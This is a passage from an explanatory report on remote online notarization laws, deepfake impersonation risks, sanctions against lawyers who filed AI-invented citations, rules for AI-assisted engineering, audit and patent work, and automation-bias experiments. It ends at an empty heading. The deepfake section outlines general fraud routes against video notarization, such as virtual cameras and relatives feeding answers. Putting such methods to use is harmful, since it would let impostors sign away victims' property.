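2. The notary identifies the customer, usually from a passport or driving licence. Many states also let notaries rely on knowing the customer personally, or on the oath of a witness who does.
3. The notary considers whether the customer is acting willingly and understands what is happening.
4. The notary completes a certificate and adds a signature and seal. In an acknowledgment, the certificate states that the customer confirmed having signed voluntarily. In a jurat, it states that the customer swore the document was true and signed it in front of the notary.
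5. The notary records the act in a journal.

Every state requires the first two steps, according to *Remote Electronic Notarization* by the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS), whose members oversee notaries in most states. Requirements for the other steps vary by state. Utah did not require a journal for in-person acts until the Utah Legislature's *Notary Amendments* (2026) made one compulsory for notaries commissioned from May 6 of that year. Notaries working for law firms and title agencies are exempt, although these employers handle many property sales.

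People disagree about how much judgment a notary's job takes. In *Bernal v. Fainter* (1984), the Supreme Court called a notary's duties "essentially clerical and ministerial". *Digitally Disguised*, a 2024 paper from the National Notary Association, a private organisation that trains notaries, replies that states have since given notaries much more discretion, for example over whether a customer has the mental capacity to sign. But the association's *Paper, Pixels, and Policy* (2026) reports that half of the states require no formal training, and that most states cap the fee at $5 to $10 for each act or signature.

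### By video

A remote online notarization (RON) takes place over live video, on an electronic document. It usually goes like this:

1. The customer uploads photographs of both sides of a driving licence or passport. An outside company's software checks whether the document is genuine, a process called credential analysis.
2. The customer answers questions drawn from credit and public records, such as which of five figures was last month's mortgage balance. Most states require four right answers out of five within two minutes. Some platforms compare the customer's face with the photograph on the ID instead.
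3. The notary talks to the customer on a live video call and considers their identity, willingness and understanding.
4. The customer signs electronically. The notary completes the certificate and attaches an electronic signature and seal, which reveal any later change to the file.
5. The platform or the notary stores a recording of the call, and many states also require an entry in an electronic journal.

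Software performs the first two steps, which are both forms of identity proofing. It also makes the file tamper-evident and saves the recording. By law, the notary still decides whether to accept the identification, judges whether the customer is willing and aware, and signs the certificate. The notary can overrule the software, but if the customer has passed both checks, the notary has only the customer's face on the screen to go by in spotting a problem.

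The *Alabama Property Protection Act of 2026*, in force since October, is unusually explicit about the notary's duties. Before a remote act, the notary must verify that the customer does not appear incompetent, confused about the consequences or under pressure. The notary must refuse if the customer does appear to be any of these, or if the notary becomes aware that the image "appears to be artificially generated". An Alabama notary who has similar doubts about a customer in the same room may refuse but does not have to.

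Refusing to complete a notarization can cost the notary money. A California bill, AB 1977, would bar notaries from charging their fee until they complete the remote act. A notary who stops because continuing would be illegal could recover the cost of using the platform but would earn nothing for their time. The rule would protect customers from paying for failed calls, but it would also give notaries a small incentive to finish doubtful ones.

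### From Virginia to nearly every state

Virginia passed the first remote online notarization law in 2011. Montana followed in 2015, then Nevada and Texas in 2017. In 2018, the National Association of Secretaries of State published standards for states to copy. The standards treated a video call as a personal appearance and called for more than one method of checking identity. The association said the standards were not an endorsement of remote notarization.

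Twenty-two states had remote online notarization laws when the pandemic began, according to the National Notary Association. In 2020 governors issued temporary orders so that people could still get documents notarized. The association repeatedly updated its article *States Take Emergency Action On Remote Notarization And Signers’ ID* (2020) as the rules changed. Many states then passed permanent laws.

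California still did not allow its own notaries to work by video. On April 2, 2020, a group of industry organisations asked the governor to confirm that the state would recognise remote notarizations performed elsewhere, according to the law firm Duane Morris (2020). He apparently issued no such order, but state law already recognised them, so a Californian could use a Virginia notary by video.

This is possible because states generally accept notarial acts that were valid where the notary performed them. The notary must be in the state that issued the commission, but the customer can usually be anywhere in the country. A state that doesn't let its own notaries work by video therefore does little to stop its residents from using video notaries in other states. One exception is Connecticut, which bars remote notarization for local property closings, even by notaries from other states, according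 to *Is Remote Online Notarization Legal and Available in All States?* (Motto, 2026), a page from the platform company Proof.

After four failed bills, California passed its own law in 2023, partly out of concern that residents would turn to notaries in states with weaker data protection. California notaries cannot start notarizing by video until the Secretary of State finishes the supporting technology, which is due by January 1, 2030, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1977 (Irwin)* (2026). That deadline can be extended if the Secretary of State tells the legislature by January 1, 2029 that the project needs more time. AB 1977, which tidies up the 2023 law, was awaiting a vote of the full Senate in mid-June 2026.

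Published counts of the states that allow remote notarization differ. NASS lists 47 states and the District of Columbia. The National Notary Association says 48 states had adopted it by 2025, which matches the NASS count if the figure includes the District. It probably does, because the association's survey did. Both counts include California, which has a law that notaries cannot yet use. Motto gives 49 states and the District at the top of its page but, further down, lists 42 states with laws in effect.

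Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. Alabama lets customers appear by video but requires notaries to sign the document in ink, and Proof lists it among the states with no RON law. Georgia's House approved an amended RON bill on March 27, 2026, and returned it to the Senate, which had not agreed to the changes by July 1.

States that already had video notarization laws kept changing them. The Washington State Legislature's *Electronic Notarial Acts* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, will also let notaries notarize paper documents by video. The customer signs the document on camera, then signs a declaration under penalty of perjury that it is the same one the notary saw. The customer has three days to send both to the notary, who completes the certificate when they arrive. The declaration is needed because the notary cannot otherwise be sure that nobody swapped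 the pages before mailing them. Washington will also let notaries administer oaths by video, and it requires them to keep recordings for at least ten years.

Utah doubled the time that remote notaries must keep recordings, to ten years. It requires an outside company to confirm the identity of most remote customers through personal questions or biometrics, in addition to the usual ID. The state also criminalized forging or misusing a notary's seal or journal.

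The SECURE Notarization Act, a proposed federal law, would let notaries in every state work by video under minimum standards, and would require federal courts and other states to recognise the results. The House passed an earlier version by voice vote in February 2023, according to ALTA, the title insurance industry's trade association, which supported it. That version did not become law. Members introduced the current bills in March and May 2025, and both were still in committee on July 1, 2026, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries' *Bill Tracking Report* (2026). They will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

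### Deepfakes

A deepfake is computer-generated video or audio that imitates a real person. The National Notary Association warned in 2024 that a fraudster could use one to pose as a homeowner and sell the house, or as an elderly parent and sign a power of attorney. The association was not aware of anyone having tried this in a real remote notarization.

The fraudster would first need a live imitation of the victim's face and voice, which is harder to make than a recorded one. The fraudster could base the imitation on photographs and videos from social media, then feed it into the call through a "virtual camera", software that the platform treats as an ordinary webcam. French researchers showed a more difficult version of this attack by taking control of two Samsung phones and inserting deepfake video into an app.

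According to the association, the easiest route is to impersonate someone the notary knows. Many states let the notary skip identity proofing for an acquaintance, so a convincing face and voice would be enough. An impostor could also pose as a witness the notary knows and vouch for a stranger. California's law already prohibits both methods of identification for remote acts, and Virginia stopped letting notaries rely on personal knowledge in July 2026. That closes the gap, but it makes people prove their identity even to notaries who have known them for years.

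If the notary doesn't know the customer, the fraudster also needs a stolen or forged ID and the answers to the personal questions. A relative could help with both. The association notes that such frauds often involve close family, and that a spouse or sibling could supply the answers from off camera.

Many platforms use liveness detection, software that checks whether a live person is in front of the camera, often by analysing a selfie taken on request. The request gives a fraudster time to prepare, so the association prefers checks that come without warning. It advises notaries to make their own by watching whether the person blinks and moves their head naturally, whether their skin matches their age, and whether their lips move in time with their voice.

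This advice will probably become less useful as better software removes these flaws. In June 2026 the California Senate Judiciary Committee cited reporting by 404 Media on software that can put another person's face on a user during a Zoom or Teams call. The committee's analysis otherwise describes how to get remote notarization started, but the committee added in a footnote that it is unclear how long a video call can count as equivalent to appearing in person. Alabama's duty to refuse artificial images has the same limitation, because it applies only when the notary notices something wrong.

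### Do more checks make a stronger one?

Platform companies argue that remote notarization is safer than in-person notarization. A notary at a desk usually looks at an ID card for a few seconds, has no database to check it against and keeps no video. A remote platform checks the customer's ID with software designed to detect forgeries, and it records the session. *Preventing Notary Fraud* (Silberstein, 2024), a paper published by Proof, calls such recordings "significant deterrents to impersonation and fraud".

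Recordings would have helped in the foreclosure scandal, where notaries certified signatures they had not witnessed. They also help an honest notary answer a complaint. But a recording of a convincing deepfake shows the victim apparently signing away their house, which could make the fraud harder to undo.

A notary also sees less on a video call than in person. Most platforms show only the customer's head, so a relative could sit just out of view, making threats or giving instructions. The law treats spotting coercion or confusion as the human part of the job, but neither the National Notary Association nor Proof cites any test of how often notaries do so, on video or in person.

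Many state laws require two kinds of identity proofing without specifying which. In Proof's *Updating the Identity Proofing Paradigm for Remote Online Notarization*, Hardy (2025) argues, against a common assumption, that what each check establishes matters more than the number of checks. One check has to validate the identity by confirming that such a person exists and that the ID is genuine, and the other has to verify that the customer is that person.

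Personal questions and face comparison both test whether the signer is the person named on the ID, but neither tests whether the ID is genuine. A fraudster could buy a victim's credit history and make a licence with the victim's name and the fraudster's own photograph. The fraudster could then answer the questions and match the photograph, passing both checks with a forged licence. Checking two IDs instead would not show that they belong to the signer, because both could be genuine and stolen. Hardy also regards personal questions as the weaker way to verify someone, and notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, does not allow them for high-assurance identity proofing.

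Two sensible checks can fail together. In an invented example, suppose a forged licence gets past credential analysis one time in ten, and a stranger guesses or buys the right answers to the identity questions one time in five. If the two are unrelated, the fraudster passes both checks in 2% of attempts. Now suppose the fraudster is the victim's sister, who looks like her and has borrowed her real licence. The licence passes every time, and the sister may know enough about the victim's finances to pass the questions four times in five. The two checks then stop only one attempt in five. Multiplying the failure rates of separate checks is reasonable only when the same advantage doesn't defeat both.

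Hardy's argument is sound, and it also suits his employer, Proof (formerly Notarize), which sells remote notarizations and identity verification. Hardy wants states to let returning customers skip the ID check and just scan their faces, because "a validated identity stays validated". This would save customers time and give them a reason to stay with the same platform. But a false identity accepted once could then pass again with only a face scan.

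The National Notary Association has interests too. It sells training, and recommends that every state require a six-hour course for new notaries and regular refreshers. It also says technology "cannot replace" the human judgment of notaries, which may be right but is what one would expect an organisation of notaries to say.

### Impersonating the notary

A fraudster may be able to forge a notarization without involving a notary. Notarized deeds are public records in most places, and each shows a notary's name, signature and seal. Silberstein describes criminals copying these onto forged deeds. Because nobody appears before a notary, better identity checks on customers don't prevent this. As with stolen engineers' seals, the real notary may not know about the forgery.

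Silberstein's remedy relies on the notary's digital signature, which a forger can't copy from an image. He proposes that each state's public list of notaries also show the public key of every notary's certificate, so that anyone receiving a document could compare the listed key with the one in the document. Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Virginia already make notaries register their certificates with the state, but as of June 2024 no state had published them. The scheme would help only if offices stopped accepting ink seals or checked them some other way, because otherwise a forger could use paper.

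States have mostly tried other measures. Virginia's 2026 law requires proof of a commission to obtain a notary's seal. It also requires court clerks with electronic land records to set up alerts for property owners. Alabama allows local recording officials to offer similar alerts by text or email. An alert normally arrives after the office has recorded the forged deed, so it doesn't prevent the fraud, but the owner may find out before the forger has sold the house. Alabama also gave its securities regulator the power to declare a fraudulent transfer void, subject to appeal, so an owner doesn't have to start with a full lawsuit.

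No published figures appear to show whether in-person or remote notarization leads to more fraud. The papers from Proof and the National Notary Association describe attack methods but give no losses for either kind. A fair comparison would need the number of frauds and the total number of notarizations of each kind, ideally for similar documents, since a house deed attracts more fraud than a school permission form. It would also need to count fraud by impostors separately from fraud with forged seals.

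Prosecutions are not much better evidence, because they include only frauds that somebody discovered and could prove. A recording makes fraud easier to discover and prove, so remote notarization could lead to more prosecutions even if it involved less fraud. The lack of known deepfake cases in 2024 is also hard to interpret, because a successful deepfake might look like an ordinary notarization until the victim complained.

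### Notarization without a notary

No jurisdiction is known to allow a notarial act without a human notary. The standards in NASS (2023) define a notary as an individual commissioned by the state, and require the notary to keep sole control of the electronic signature and seal. A company can run the platform but cannot be the notary.

Utah has come closest to removing the need for a notary. As introduced in February 2026, the Utah Legislature's *Electronic Records Amendments* (2026) would have let counties record documents without notarization. Software would verify the signer's identity and make later changes to the file detectable. For recording purposes, such a document would have had "the same legal effect" as one with a notary's certificate. The sponsor told a Senate committee that the new process would replace remote notarization, according to UASD's *Senate Judiciary, Law Enforcement,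 and Criminal Justice Committee* (2026), a hearing summary by an association of local government districts.

The version that the Utah Legislature passed is less clear. It still lets a county record "digitally authenticated" documents if the state archivist approves the county's system, and it requires identity checks at least as strict as those for remote notarization. But it omits both the sentence about equal legal effect and an amendment that would have let digital authentication satisfy a requirement to notarize. A deed that needs a notary's certificate for recording therefore probably still needs one. Where a county does accept a document without a notary, software checks the signer's identity, but no one judges whether the signer is willing and aware.

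That judgment is only a small part of a notary's work in France, Germany and much of Latin America. In these civil-law systems, a notary is a trained lawyer who holds a public office. The notary drafts or examines the document, checks that it is legal, and explains its consequences to the parties. The notary owes a duty to all of them rather than to one side. A German notary must normally read the deed aloud to the parties before they sign. The finished document has special weight as evidence, and a creditor can often enforce it without first suing.

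Unlike an American notary, a civil-law notary is responsible for what the document says and may be liable for bad advice. Software that identified people perfectly would do most of an American notary's job but none of a civil-law notary's legal work. For the same reason, video changes a civil-law notary's job less. German notaries have been able to set up some companies by video since 2022, but they still have to explain the documents.

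Louisiana, whose law has French and Spanish roots, is partly an exception within the United States. Its notaries can draft many legal documents, and its "authentic acts", which the parties sign before a notary and two witnesses, resemble civil-law deeds. In spring 2026, both houses of the legislature asked the state's law institute to study how to allow authentic acts by video and to propose legislation, according to the Pennsylvania Association of Notaries.

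## Signed work drafted by AI, 2023 to 2026

A civil-law notary is responsible for what a document says, and so is an American lawyer who signs a court filing. Since 2023, lawyers have repeatedly signed filings that cite cases AI made up. Engineers, auditors and patent lawyers also sign work that software helped to draft, but fewer of their mistakes become public. Mistakes in court filings are easier to discover because most filings are public, the opposing side has a strong incentive to check them, and it takes about a minute to look up a case and find that it doesn't exist.

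### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers almost every paper that a lawyer files in a federal civil case. By filing it, the lawyer certifies four things to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances":

1. The paper has no improper purpose, such as harassment or delay.
2. Its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing the law.
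3. Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
4. Its denials of the other side's claims have a reasonable basis.

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 doesn't mention AI or define the reasonable inquiry it requires of lawyers who sign court filings. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court said that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on. If a brief cites 30 cases, reading the relevant part of each would take ten hours at 20 minutes per case, while confirming that all 30 exist might take half an hour. A chatbot can draft the brief in a few minutes.

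The best-known failure came in *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a response, and it produced at least six nonexistent decisions, with quotations, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief, without looking up the cases.

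Avianca's lawyers couldn't find the cited opinions either, and the judge, Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to supply copies. They filed what appeared to be the opinions, but ChatGPT had written those too. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (quoted in Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

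LoDuca had signed without review, but that alone might not have led to a fine. A party that asks for Rule 11 sanctions must first give the other side 21 days to withdraw the paper. Castel acted on his own initiative, without that grace period, and in such cases the appeals court that covers New York requires bad faith, not just carelessness. He found bad faith largely in what the lawyers did after people began to question the filing, including "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements". The outcome might have been different if they had admitted the mistake at once.

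### Counting invented citations

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. On October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill. Most involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes. Rule 11 applies to them too, but they have no professional licence that could be revoked.

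The database grew from 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025) to 712 by December, when Charlotin was adding five or six a day (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). The pace then seems to have levelled off. Between May 17 and October 10, 2026, the total rose from 1,455 to 2,184, or about five a day.

Meanwhile, more lawyers were using AI. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used it at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. A steady number of cases despite growing use could mean that the models produce fewer fake citations or that people check more. It could also mean that judges no longer write about every fake citation, or that the database isn't keeping up with new cases.

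The count can't settle this because it doesn't give an error rate. Nobody knows how many filings people draft with AI. If Americans had filed one million such papers, the 1,492 American cases would be about 0.15% of them, and if they had filed 50 million, about 0.003%. Both figures leave out fake citations that no one noticed or that a judge ignored. Charlotin told NPR in 2025 that he suspected there were "many, many, many more".

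Counts also depend on the unit and on what qualifies as a case. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, which a database of decisions would presumably list as a single case. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) describes a British tracker that reached 100 in October 2026, but that total combines suspected and confirmed cases, whereas Charlotin mostly leaves out allegations.

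For the same reasons, the database can't show which tools are safest. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that people who filed invented material had most often used chatbots, but that may only be because most people use chatbots.

Tests of AI legal research tools give error rates for answers that no lawyer has checked, rather than for signed work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues on specialised tools that retrieve real documents before answering. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their responses to test questions, but they have changed a good deal since then.

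### How courts have responded

Fines have risen well above $5,000. American courts imposed more than $145,000 in sanctions for AI hallucinations in the first quarter of 2026, according to the website ComplianceHub. Most of that came from one federal case in Oregon, where the fines and costs reached about $110,000, then a record. A New York federal judge ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

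Some of the heaviest penalties end a case or bar the lawyer. The New York judge had already imposed sanctions that end the case against the side at fault, so a client can lose because of what their lawyer signed. In Massachusetts, a federal judge barred a lawyer from an insurance case after finding fictitious citations in three filings. The European Court of Human Rights banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of errors, according to So (2026), in *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*.

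Courts have been more lenient with signers who admit their mistakes. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief containing invented authorities. The judge fined only two. The third was the local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the court who works with an out-of-state team. He said he had received the brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors. Sparing him rewarded honesty, but it also gave other local counsel less reason to refuse a brief that arrives too late to read.

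Invented cases are the easiest errors to catch. New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A legal database would not have exposed the false testimony, because the error was about the trial record. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer whose brief cited real cases but quoted words they did not contain. When told about the misquotations, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 himself and did not sanction the firm.

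UNC Law Library reports that in May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules to require filings to include verification that the legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". This turns part of the vague duty of reasonable inquiry into two specific statements. A lawyer who signed them without checking would find it hard to claim an honest misunderstanding. But a lawyer can cite a real case accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and the signer's statement remains the only evidence that they checked.

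### Must an engineer be able to do it without AI?

Engineering regulators have specified how to check AI output in more detail than courts have. In August 2025 NCEES, the council of American engineering and surveying boards, adopted a position statement at a meeting attended by delegates from 67 of its 69 member boards. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reprints the statement. Under it, engineers "retain ultimate responsibility for decisions", must not use AI to work outside their competence, and must independently check its output before relying on it. The results should be verifiable, with the methods, data sources and assumptions written down.

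The statement, like NCEES's model rules, binds nobody until a state adopts it. Idaho's board sent it to licensees for their "awareness and consideration" and told them it was not part of Idaho law.

North Carolina had adopted much stricter guidelines a month earlier. In *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), the state's engineering board applied its existing rule on responsible charge to AI. An engineer who uses AI must oversee all input data and be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". The engineer should use only data they have verified and keep records of the inputs, the outputs, how they assessed the tool and how they validated the results.

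The reproduction rule makes sense for routine calculations. If software sizes a beam, an engineer who couldn't size it unaided should not seal the drawing. The rule is harder to apply when the software's advantage is trying far more designs than a person can.

Suppose a roof truss has 20 steel members, and the designer can choose each one from 30 standard sizes. That gives about 3.5 × 10²⁹ possible designs. An AI program tries 100,000 of them and proposes the lightest one that meets the building code. At half an hour per design, an engineer would need 25 years of full-time work to repeat the search. If "reproducing the output" means repeating the search, no engineer could seal the design.

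Checking the proposed truss is much easier. The engineer calculates the force in each of the 20 members under the loads the code requires and compares it with what the member can carry. This might take a day or two by hand, or a few minutes with conventional structural software. If the output is the claim that this truss is safe, the engineer can reproduce it without AI. This reading is more sensible because the engineer is sealing one truss, not the 99,999 rejected ones. The engineer still couldn't confirm that it was the lightest, but that affects cost more than safety.

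Other outputs are claims about the search itself. A program might examine two million combinations of wind, snow and equipment loads and report that none overloads the truss. Checking the ten that look worst would not show that the rest are safe. The engineer would need a conventional program that can run them all, or a pessimistic calculation that covers every combination at once. If neither is possible, even the sensible reading of the rule would bar the engineer from relying on the result. That seems right for a safety claim, although the rule will exclude more useful results as AI gets better at analyses that no other software can do.

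The guidelines also don't define AI, so it's unclear whether they cover ordinary optimisation software, which has long searched more designs than anyone could check by hand. If they don't, an engineer could use that software to reproduce the AI's search, but if they do, North Carolina has put a new condition on software that engineers already use.

PEGNL, which licenses engineers in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, takes a different approach. Its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) requires engineers to test an AI tool on problems with known answers, see how it responds to changed inputs, and record the results, but it does not require them to be able to reproduce the output. If nobody can inspect how the tool works, as with most language models, engineers must review its output independently. They must also record the tool's version, what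 they used it for and how they validated the work, and tell clients when AI materially influenced it.

Testing a tool on problems with known answers is useful but leaves room for error. A tool that gets all 100 test problems right could still have an error rate as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about nine of the next 300 designs would be wrong. The calculation also assumes that the test problems resemble the real work. PEGNL's separate requirement to verify each output is therefore essential, but engineers may do this by "traditional methods or professional judgment". An engineer who only looked at a drawing and thought it seemed fine could claim to have used professional judgment.

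### An adequate review and an inadequate one

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (NSPE, 2025) describes a case in which the ethics board of NSPE, an engineers' society, considered how much review is enough. Engineer A, an environmental engineer, had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and also design infrastructure changes at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had retired. Engineer A used AI for first drafts of both the report and the design.

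Engineer A checked the report's key facts against journal articles, searched online for copied phrases and adjusted the wording. The client thought the report was satisfactory, except that it read as though two people had written it. Engineer A gave the design only a cursory review, despite never having used the drafting tool before. The client found that the design had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

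The board found the review of the report adequate and compared it to checking an intern's draft. It still criticised Engineer A for uploading the client's confidential information without permission and for leaving out technical citations. The design was a clearer violation, because Engineer A had sealed it without being in responsible charge. The board said that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's work, and that an engineer should set the guidelines and constraints at the start, challenge the output, and accept it only after understanding it.

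This doesn't entirely fit NSPE's own definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing a document after somebody else has prepared it is not enough. Engineer A gave the software the client's information and refined the prompts for the report, and the board seems to have counted this as direction and control. But Engineer A also supplied the information for the design. The report and the design differed mainly in how well Engineer A reviewed them afterward, so in practice a thorough review may do more to satisfy the board than its definition suggests.

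The case is also easier than many real ones because the client noticed the errors. If the design had happened to be correct, a cursory review would have been just as inadequate, but probably no one would have found out.

The board is inconsistent on disclosure. In its discussion, it argues that AI's large contribution to the documents warranted telling the client, under the duty to give credit for engineering work. But it concludes that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so.

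NCEES apparently did not turn its position on AI into a model rule in 2026. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists the 13 amendments to its model law and rules scheduled for a vote that August. They deal with matters such as exams, work experience and retired licensees, and none mentions AI. According to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), one committee reviewed both the rules of conduct and the rule on seals, and its main work on AI was a webinar for enforcement staff.

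Fake seals got more attention. Many boards had reported an increase in them, and another committee proposed clearer definitions of a seal and a digital signature, though it admitted that these would not stop the fraud. Its chair suggested replacing seals with a digital authentication system like those used in banking. NCEES usually asks a committee to draft a change at one annual meeting and votes on it at the next. A model rule on AI is therefore unlikely before 2027, and states would still have to adopt it.

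### AI in audits

Auditors have the most detailed documentation rules of any of these professions, and regulators have mostly applied them to AI unchanged. The PCAOB, the American audit regulator, makes the engagement partner responsible for the audit and for supervising the people who work on it. In July 2024 its staff reported on discussions with audit firms about generative AI, which the firms were using mainly for administration and research. The firms said that anyone who used it remained responsible for the work, and that supervisors had to review that work as closely as any other.

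The PCAOB has also updated its standards for software that analyses a company's data. The changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. Such software might compare all 40,000 of a company's sales with its shipping and payment records, where auditors once examined a sample of 60. The new rules cover how auditors should evaluate the reliability of electronic information and follow up on items the software flags. They don't set special requirements for generative AI.

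An audit file has to let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. It must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. If a language model reads 5,000 leases and picks out 40 with unusual terms, the file would have to list the 40, explain what the team asked the model to find, and show how the team checked that the model hadn't missed any others. The file would presumably name whoever ran the model as the person who did the work, even if they had read only the 40.

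Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), published its first guidance on AI in audits in June 2025. The guidance works through a hypothetical AI tool and explains what firms should document, but adds no new requirements. The partner who signs the opinion is still responsible for it. The FRC also reviewed how the six largest firms approve automated tools and found that they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. This is a serious gap because a firm that doesn't measure the effect can't tell whether its partners are catching the software's mistakes, even if each file looks complete.

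### Patent filings

The US Patent and Trademark Office has the strictest rules of these bodies on the act of signing. A person must sign most correspondence, either by hand or by personally typing their name between two slashes, as in /Jane Smith/. In guidance published in April 2024, the Office explained that an AI system therefore cannot sign, or enter a person's signature for them. General American law on electronic signatures is looser and lets a program apply a signature on behalf of the person using it.

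Whoever files the paper also certifies, in terms much like those of Rule 11, that they have made a reasonable inquiry. According to the guidance, simply relying on an AI tool's accuracy is not a reasonable inquiry. The Office can strike a paper that breaks the rule, end the proceedings or refer the lawyer for discipline. Applicants generally don't have to disclose that they used AI unless its use is material to whether they should get the patent.

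Two kinds of error are particularly likely with AI drafting. First, applicants must tell the Office about earlier inventions they know to be relevant, and software can now produce lists of hundreds. Under the guidance, filing such a list without reviewing it may break the certification rule. Second, patent applications can describe experiments nobody has carried out, as long as they don't present them as completed. An AI that changes "the mixture is heated" to "the mixture was heated" may turn a legitimate prediction into a false report, and a signer could easily miss the change.

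### How the four compare

| Signed document | What the signer must check | Required record of the check | Who else examines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court filing, under Rule 11 | The facts and law, by reasonable inquiry, including reading the cases cited | None | The opposing side and the judge |
| Engineering plans, in North Carolina | All of the work, with the ability to reproduce AI output without AI | Data inputs and outputs, calculations, assessment of the tool and validation | The permit office, sometimes |
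| Audit opinion, under PCAOB rules | Whether the team has enough evidence for the opinion | The work, evidence and conclusions, with the names of those who did and reviewed it | PCAOB inspectors, for some audits |
| Patent filing | The facts and law, by reasonable inquiry | None | A patent examiner |

Under all four, the signer is fully responsible, even for an AI's mistakes. This is simple to enforce once someone has found an error, because nobody has to work out whether the person or the software caused it. It does less to prevent errors, since a busy signer may reasonably expect most of them to go unnoticed.

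The differences in record-keeping partly make sense. A court can manage without a record of the lawyer's checks because an opponent will probably look up the cases. A patent examiner reads every application but has no laboratory to repeat the experiments. Often nobody reads an engineer's calculations after the engineer seals them, so the engineer's own records may be the only way to find out later what the engineer checked.

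Written records are also becoming easier to fake. Staff at BF Borgers had to copy old workpapers and change the dates, which left traces for investigators to find. A language model could write new, plausible checking notes for every project. Signers would find it harder to prepare for questioning than to fake records. An engineer who had only skimmed an AI's design would probably struggle to explain the size of a particular structural member. North Carolina's board can ask such questions, but it would first have to pick that project.

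## Experiments on people who check AI output, 2023 to 2026

An engineer can read an AI-generated design from start to finish, keep honest notes and still approve a mistake. One likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to defer to software even when it is wrong. A person may follow a bad suggestion or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation and later in medicine.

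Automation bias affects signers who do review the document, so it is a different problem from signing without review. Review protects people only when the signer catches an error in the AI's draft. If signers defer to the software when its draft is wrong, their review makes the work no safer.

Researchers can't tell from signed documents how often signers miss errors, because a missed error looks the same as correct work. They therefore give professionals advice containing known errors and count how many the professionals miss.

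### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment dates from 2023. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made these up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence in the product. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

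*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment from 2025. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with AI and once without, and some of the AI's findings were false alarms.

| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, with right and then wrong advice | Scans rated clear, without AI and then with a false alarm |
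|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7%, falling to 19.8% | 63.3%, falling to 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, falling to 24.8% | 60.0%, falling to 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3%, falling to 45.5% | 63.3%, unchanged |

Experience helped in both experiments, but by different amounts. The very experienced aneurysm readers ignored the false alarms, while the very experienced mammography readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Each percentage in the aneurysm column is based on only 30 readings, so "unchanged" could easily hide a moderate effect. The mammography study compared bad advice with good advice rather than with unaided reading, so its figures overstate the harm if good advice raised the readers' scores.

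Software can also mislead reviewers when it fails to flag a problem. Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, they detected a median of 71% unaided but 39% with the AI. An auditor who relies on a model to pick out the unusual leases among thousands runs a similar risk of missing those the model doesn't flag.

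### Doctors and language models

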